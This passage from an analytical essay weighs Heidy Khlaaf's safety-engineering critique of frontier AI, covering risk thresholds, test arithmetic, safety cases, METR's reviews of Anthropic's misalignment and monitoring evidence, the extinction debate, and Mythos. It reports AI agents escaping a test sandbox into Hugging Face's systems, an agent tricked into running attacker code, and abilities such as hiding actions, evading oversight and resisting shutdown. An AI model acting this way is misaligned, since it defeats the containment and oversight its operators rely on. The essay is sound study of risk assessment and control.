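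These figures specify a size of damage, but an engineering threshold also specifies how often society will tolerate damage of that size. Britain's Health and Safety Executive provides a close comparison. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Under that rule, an inspector can reject a plant with an estimated probability of 1 in 1,000 and let one at 1 in 50,000 proceed to further scrutiny. SB 53 gives no figure for separating the two. It also tests each incident separately, so a model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of 100 incidents would never reach the limit, despite 4,000 deaths in total.

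SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so they still make the decision that Khlaaf wants to take away from them. The phrase "unreasonable risk" comes closer to defining how much risk is tolerable. It resembles "reasonable assurance", the standard American regulators used to license reactors before they defined it numerically, and legislators could do the same for AI by starting with a phrase and adding a number later.

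### The scaling objection

Khlaaf concludes that developers must narrow what a general-purpose model is used for, because nobody can list all its hazards. One could equally conclude that a method built for reactors and aircraft does not fit this technology, and that insisting on it would leave no workable test for deciding whether to release general models.

The arithmetic of testing makes the problem concrete. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the boundary of SIL 4. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of n tests in a row without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the developer needs that probability to be at most 5%, which requires

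n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. Showing a rate below 1 in 100, the boundary of SIL 2, takes about 300 tests without a failure.

A language model can answer 30,000 questions quickly, so running that many tests is feasible, although somebody must judge the answers. Choosing the questions is harder. The calculation only works if the tests are independent and drawn from real use in the right proportions. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 office tasks but once in 100 questions about drug doses, and one test question in 1,000 is about doses. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 50,000, so it has a 55% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. That result would be sound for the test's mix of questions, but a hospital that used the model only for doses would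 see about one failure in every 100 questions.

People who attack a model look for the inputs on which it fails, so a random sample of ordinary use cannot predict how often they will succeed.

The same calculation applies to physical systems. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), which Khlaaf and Myers West cite, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers. Unlike general-purpose AI models, though, self-driving cars have a single task and operate on roads that engineers can describe.

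In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) address the lack of reliable estimates. They discuss AI companies in general and are not replying to Khlaaf. In their example, a risk threshold limits how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but too hard to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds, so they agree with Khlaaf about who should eventually decide.

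Their compromise is sensible for now, but it does not remove the uncertainty. If nobody can estimate how much a given ability raises the risk, a company cannot be confident that it has set the capability threshold in the right place.

Clymer and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid having to list every use of a model. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, they describe four ways to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is especially useful here, because a model that cannot help make a weapon cannot do so in any application. The Codex team used the same reasoning when it rated the weapons hazard improbable. However, this argument stops holding as models become more capable.

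Khlaaf and Myers West do not accept these as safety cases in the established sense, again because "catastrophe" is not quantified. They also think such work misunderstands a known weakness of safety cases, which is that authors tend to collect evidence in their own favour. Engineers already counter this with "defeaters", explicit reasons why a claim might be false, which the authors must answer. Khlaaf and Myers West think Habli and colleagues' paper improves the quality of argument, but object that it still lacks a concrete threshold and leaves the acceptable level of risk to "AI advisors".

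### Certifying uses and deciding on release

Khlaaf's main reply is that engineers should certify uses instead of models, much as aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs. A hospital would define its own operational design domain, list the hazards there, and test the model in that setting. This works well for the drug-dose example because the hospital would draw its test questions from its own wards, so the results from 300 or 30,000 questions would be evidence of how the model performs there.

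Khlaaf is also right that a model's failure to meet a standard is no reason to lower the standard. If nobody can show that a language model meets any SIL, nobody should rely on it for a safety function that requires one.

This does not yet help the developer, who must decide whether to release a model before most of its uses exist. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) offer a useful distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context, such as a self-driving car on certain roads. Upstream safety concerns dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model that evades human control or explains how to make a bomb. They think each field could learn from the other. For instance, downstream engineers know that several safeguards may share a weakness and fail together, which is worth checking when a developer combines several filters.

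Certifying specific uses works much better for downstream applications. The car industry has a procedure for components whose final use is unknown, called the "safety element out of context". The supplier states its assumptions about the eventual vehicle, and the carmaker must check them. A model developer could likewise state its assumptions for hospitals and banks to check. But a hospital's certificate does nothing to stop a person who wants help with a weapon, because that person will not check the developer's assumptions or stay within an operational design domain.

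Khlaaf's own earlier work suggests a better answer than the analogy with aircraft. The Codex team assessed the Codex API, a service through which customers send requests to the model under access rules and limits that OpenAI controlled, rather than the model in the abstract. Providing a service to the public is itself a use, and a developer can analyse who will have access, what they might attempt and what the controls would stop. The resulting list of hazards will be incomplete and the probabilities will be rough, but they still give the developer a basis for deciding whether to release. The approach works less well if a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without the service's controls.

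Traditional assurance may suit Anthropic's internal use of its models even better. In its August report, Anthropic treats catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use, and SiliconANGLE reports that the company's staff already "heavily used" an unreleased model. Anthropic knows who its internal users are, controls the computers, and can monitor what the model does, so it could write an operational design domain for internal use now.

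Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. So a developer can also delay release when it thinks the evidence is too weak. But Khlaaf's principles do not give it a standard for ending the delay, because the public limits she wants may take years or decades to agree on.

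### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR also prepared an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so outside criticism seems to have had some effect on the text.

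The August report covered misalignment in more depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The conclusion therefore rests largely on inability, the only one of Clymer and colleagues' arguments that gets weaker with each new model.

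METR described this review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic reported in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but it was less confident in that judgment than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and METR could not settle whether the models had crossed this capability threshold, even though METR had extensive access to the company's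 private data. This is awkward for Anthropic and for Koessler and colleagues, who preferred capability thresholds because they considered them easier to evaluate.

Readers cannot settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

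Khlaaf's criticism has support from people who do not share her view of AI risk. Cotra (2026) takes seriously the possibility of humanity losing control of AI, but writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready, because there are no settled ways to measure whether a model would try to escape control. Khlaaf is more concerned with who judges the risk. She told The Intercept in September 2026, in a remark that AI Now Institute reproduces, that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. METR's reviews reduce that conflict, but as long as Anthropic can withhold the decisive evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

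## The dispute over what "safety" should cover

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon posted that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (The Washington Times, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of human extinction within a decade (Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). Hubinger called the current risk "low" but worried about systems that could improve themselves (Holyrood, *Researchers warn AI ‘could kill us all’*, 2026).

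Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and turn out safe, now also saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity* (2026) reported that several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons.

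Journalists looking for a sceptic often called Khlaaf. The AI Now Institute lists seven pieces by or featuring her between 15 September and 10 November. In the Guardian on 15 September she asked for evidence and concrete examples, and on CNN two days later she said that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A Nature feature on 22 September reported that she called the extinction threat "fear-mongering" and was much more concerned about AI's "low reliability and accuracy rates in critical environments". In WIRED on 10 November she pointed to the existing field of risk assessment. She brought her definition of safety into the argument by repeatedly shifting the question from what a future system might do to whether present systems work where lives depend on them.

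Khlaaf wrote one of the seven herself, a Nature op-ed also dated 22 September and titled *Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate*. She wrote that high-risk industries from aviation to banking face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, and that AI companies should too. A week earlier, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), OpenAI had said that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, the kind of arrangement she warns against in her title.

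Khlaaf's case for oversight doesn't depend on rejecting extinction risk, and on oversight she is closer to some of the people she calls fear-mongers than the coverage suggests. Coxon thinks neither company is acting responsibly, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that month calling for more outside observers. However, an observer who cannot fine or stop a company is much weaker than an aviation regulator.

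The spread of the comparison between AI and other industries is poor evidence of Khlaaf's influence, because others were also making it without her. Axios remarked on 9 September 2026, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, recommends the nuclear industry as a model.

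Some critics go further and question why the warnings exist. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry imposed. Boyan Milanov, Khlaaf's colleague at AI Now, has argued that calls for regulation from inside the industry are attempts by companies to write their own standards. Such a motive may explain why a company would exaggerate, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. It is also a poor explanation for some of the people involved. Coxon had just quit. In a 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction could be more likely than not, called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, which would ruin the companies' plans.

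### Testing an extinction claim

Khlaaf told CNN that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. People with a commercial stake in AI's progress also object to unfalsifiable claims. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize makes this complaint against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that AI will kill everyone.

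Hubinger's estimate supports part of the objection because it is hard to test. Humanity surviving the decade would not refute him, since a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival. Survival would shift the odds towards a sceptic who put the risk near zero, but only by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to check the estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who is himself worried about extinction, calls such probabilities a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

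However, nuclear engineering has the same difficulty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, before any plant of the kind it studied had melted down. A reactor with that risk has a 99.8% chance of running for 40 years without such an accident, so an inspector would learn almost nothing about the risk by watching it.

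The study's analysts assessed the parts instead. They started from an event such as a broken cooling pipe and asked, step by step, whether each safety system would work. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 demands, the core will melt by that route about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can check this estimate without waiting that long, because they have records of pipes breaking and pumps failing to start.

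The study's account of how accidents happen held up better than its probabilities. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and the next year a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. But the study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important contributors to the risk, and both played a part in that accident.

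Extinction scenarios are partly falsifiable. Axios lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before humans could lose control: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can test for each of these, and the results could count for or against the risk. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause such a loss of control.

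Researchers can also analyze the last step in extinction scenarios, how anything could kill every human being. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer treated extinction by AI as a hypothesis to disprove and argued that it would be harder to bring about than many people believe. Krueger distinguishes a sudden takeover by a rogue AI from a gradual loss of human power. The gradual version is harder to test because it has no obvious moment of failure.

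Most of the steps between a dangerous AI ability and human extinction have no known failure rates. Nobody knows how often safeguards would fail against a system that is trying to get past them, and such a system, unlike a pump, could look for the weakest one. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist and science communicator Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that each step from a dangerous ability to extinction by a given date needs its own argument, and that the uncertainties may be linked. Five steps at 50% each give a combined probability of about 3% if they are independent, but up to 50% if they tend to happen together. An analyst who had to guess the inputs could defend nearly any figure in that range.

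Davila Montenegro still thinks forecasters can analyze an event that has no historical frequency, so long as they state their assumptions and explain which observations would change their minds. This seems a better standard than Khlaaf's. It counts against giving only a percentage and a date, but allows a scenario whose early steps people can check. For example, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research bear directly on Hubinger's worry about self-improvement, though METR and Anthropic have found them hard to agree on.

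Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, raises a complaint that an engineer would recognise. He writes risk as

R = H × E × V,

where H is the probability of a hazard, E the value of what is exposed to it and V how vulnerable that is. The exposure here is all future human life, but the hazard is just "AI", which he finds far too vague for a discussion of human extinction. That is fair to much of the September debate. It is also fixable. "An AI agent with access to a company's computers pursues a goal its operators did not give it, and they cannot shut it down" describes a condition that can lead to harm, and an analyst could enter it in a hazard table.

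A further problem for Khlaaf comes from her own discipline. In safety engineering, the burden of proof is on the operator to show that a plant is safe enough, not on the neighbours to show that it will explode. Khlaaf seems to reverse this burden when she asks the people who warn of extinction for falsifiable proof. She could reply that the burden passes to the operator only after someone has identified a credible hazard, since otherwise any imaginable disaster would stop any project. The dispute is then about how much of a causal explanation a hazard needs to be credible.

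The answer matters because the scale Khlaaf recommends sets a very low limit on acceptable risk. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly 100 times the upper bound of 1 in 10,000 that Chauncey Starr proposed for a person's yearly risk from nuclear power. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be at Starr's limit, without counting how much worse it is for everyone to die at once. His estimate is still poorly founded, but a regulator applying Khlaaf's principles would probably ask Anthropic for evidence that the true figure is far lower rather than drop the subject.

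### Whose harms count

In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simple definition that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find this definition in tension with the field's habits of describing its goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems and of treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

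They consider both habits unfortunate. They ask which concept of AI safety would be best, and choose the simple one because it gives work on bias, misinformation and privacy the same standing as work the field has treated as central. People should then judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

The first half of this supports Khlaaf, who also objects to a definition of safety built around speculative catastrophe. The second half criticises a trend rather than her in particular, but it partly applies to her. Her definition of safety as the prevention of harm is nearly the same as theirs, yet the methods she asks for need a system with a stated use, a list of hazards and a threshold. These methods suit misinformation poorly, because no component fails when a chatbot helps to spread a rumour, and it is hard to say what the "operational design domain" of a public debate would be. If only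 work rooted in engineering counted as safety, researchers on such harms would lose out, as would lawyers and social scientists.

Khlaaf has a decent answer, since her own hazard tables are broader than this objection suggests. One of her sample hazards is a biased cancer classifier that under-represents some patients, and the Codex analysis drew hazards from the law as well as from system design. She can also reply that a research field can be open to everybody while approval of systems stays strict, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini are asking who belongs to the field, whereas she is mostly asking what evidence should be required before a system is used in a hospital or a weapon.

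Their definition conflicts more with her exclusion of alignment. Research that tries to stop an AI system from pursuing a harmful goal aims to reduce harm from AI, so it counts as safety research, as does research on extinction. Whether a particular project has merit is a separate question.

Alignment researchers have long connected alignment to safety in engineering terms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, treats a wrongly specified objective as a source of accidents. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and nobody told it not to. On this view, a system that pursues an unintended goal is a hazard in itself, and alignment is one way to control it. Milanov told Politico, in a remark the AI Now Institute reproduces, that alignment will "never be reliable enough to replace proper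 safety". He may well be right, but alignment can still be part of safety, just as brakes are safety equipment even though they cannot replace seat belts.

Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, for *AI safety for everyone* (2025). They found that the field already includes a large body of concrete work on the problems of current systems, including robustness to inputs an attacker has designed to fool a model, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They see this work as a natural extension of older technological safety practice. They worry that tying safety to existential risk drives away researchers with other concerns, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general.

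That last worry resembles Khlaaf's complaint that the new usage has weakened the word's meaning. But the review also suggests that many researchers never abandoned the older sense of safety, which counts against her broader picture. Her criticism applies better to a few companies and the organisations around them than to "AI safety" as a whole. The review covers mostly peer-reviewed papers, though, so it will undercount research on catastrophic risk, much of which appears in company reports and online posts.

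### Mythos and the charge of underrating AI

Khlaaf's argument for focusing on present dangers would be less convincing if she misjudged what present systems can do. Her comments on Anthropic's Mythos model are the main test. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted access to it, saying that its skill at finding security flaws made it too dangerous for general release. Khlaaf told the Observer that the company had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. She told the Guardian that the restriction kept independent experts from checking the claims, and called the announcement "strategic". Later that month she told the BBC that there were "a lot of cracks" in the story of an all-powerful Mythos, and by June the Guardian was quoting her description of it as "a marketing post".

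A false-positive rate is the share of sound items that a tool wrongly flags. When flaws are rare, even a low rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a serious flaw, and a tool catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the sound ones. It will raise about 109 alarms, of which only 9, or about 8%, are real. A company that advertised the nine flaws but left out the hundred or so false alarms would badly mislead buyers.

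In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no one's data.

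This is strong evidence against the idea that Mythos was mostly marketing. It also supplied some of the evidence Khlaaf had asked for. Outside experts can check an attack on a published scheme, and the two years of failed attempts provide a rough comparison, though with human cryptographers and not with automated tools. A single success still gives no false-positive rate. Her April request for evidence was reasonable and remains partly unanswered, but she now seems to have underestimated what the evidence would show.

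A model's error rate and its best result matter for different decisions. A bank choosing a tool to scan its software needs to know how often the tool is wrong. Someone assessing how dangerous a model would be in an attacker's hands should care more about its best result, because an attacker can try a hundred false leads and needs only one that works. Khlaaf tends to assess this danger with evidence suited to judging a tool's reliability.

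An AI model can also be both capable and unreliable. In July AI Now published "Friendly Fire", a proof of concept showing that an AI coding agent asked to look for security holes may run an attacker's code instead. For Khlaaf's purposes, a model that breaks a signature scheme one week and falls for a trick the next may be the worst combination of the two.

Her more general claim in 2025, that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, has fared worse. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and the main result was proved in the proof-checking language Lean (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). Because the problem was still open, its solution cannot have been in any training data.

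Khlaaf in particular should not defend the claim by saying that the models only recombined definitions and techniques that were in the data. Mathematicians also work largely by recombining what they have learned, and if every success counts as "inside the training data" after the fact, no observation could refute the claim.

The narrower claim that models can fail when the conditions of use differ from those of training still holds. The Air Force's missile detector, for example, failed when the camera angle changed. Mathematics is also an unusually forgiving setting because a checker can reject every wrong proof and keep the one that works, while a person approving a target has no such checker. The OpenAI result therefore refutes a statement about what neural networks can do but leaves Khlaaf's argument about critical systems mostly unaffected, although that argument would be stronger if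 it didn't depend on limits of ability.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI agents left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Headline writers treated this as a machine going rogue, and TIME asked in its headline how OpenAI had "lost control" of a model. Axios wrote more generally in September that recent agents had acted "autonomously and maliciously" in ways that resemble the rogue AI some people fear.

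Khlaaf saw the hack as a security failure. She told NBC that the companies had released too little about their security for anyone to judge how serious the hack was, and that it stemmed from "a task with poor parameters" rather than an AI acting without human control. She told TIME that sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test software, are "notoriously insecure". In September she told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data.

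She is probably right that better containment would have prevented the harm. But "a task with poor parameters" is close to what alignment researchers mean by a badly specified objective, like the one that led the cleaning robot to knock over the vase, so her own explanation includes an alignment failure as well as a security failure. The two readings are also compatible, since a containment failure often looks to the operator like losing control of the system. The weaker part of the other account is the word "maliciously", because an agent can do all this without wishing anyone ill.

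An engineer would model the accident as happening only when the agents try to go beyond their task and the barrier fails to stop them. If agents try in 1 test out of 100 and the barrier fails 1 time in 10, an escape happens about once in 1,000 tests. Making either event ten times less likely cuts that to about once in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the barrier's failure rate stays constant. That rate will rise if agents get better at finding gaps, so a sandbox that was good enough for ordinary software, or for last year's model, may not be good enough for this year's. Khlaaf's rule that engineers can judge a system safe only for stated conditions also applies to the sandbox, and those conditions include how capable the agent inside it is.
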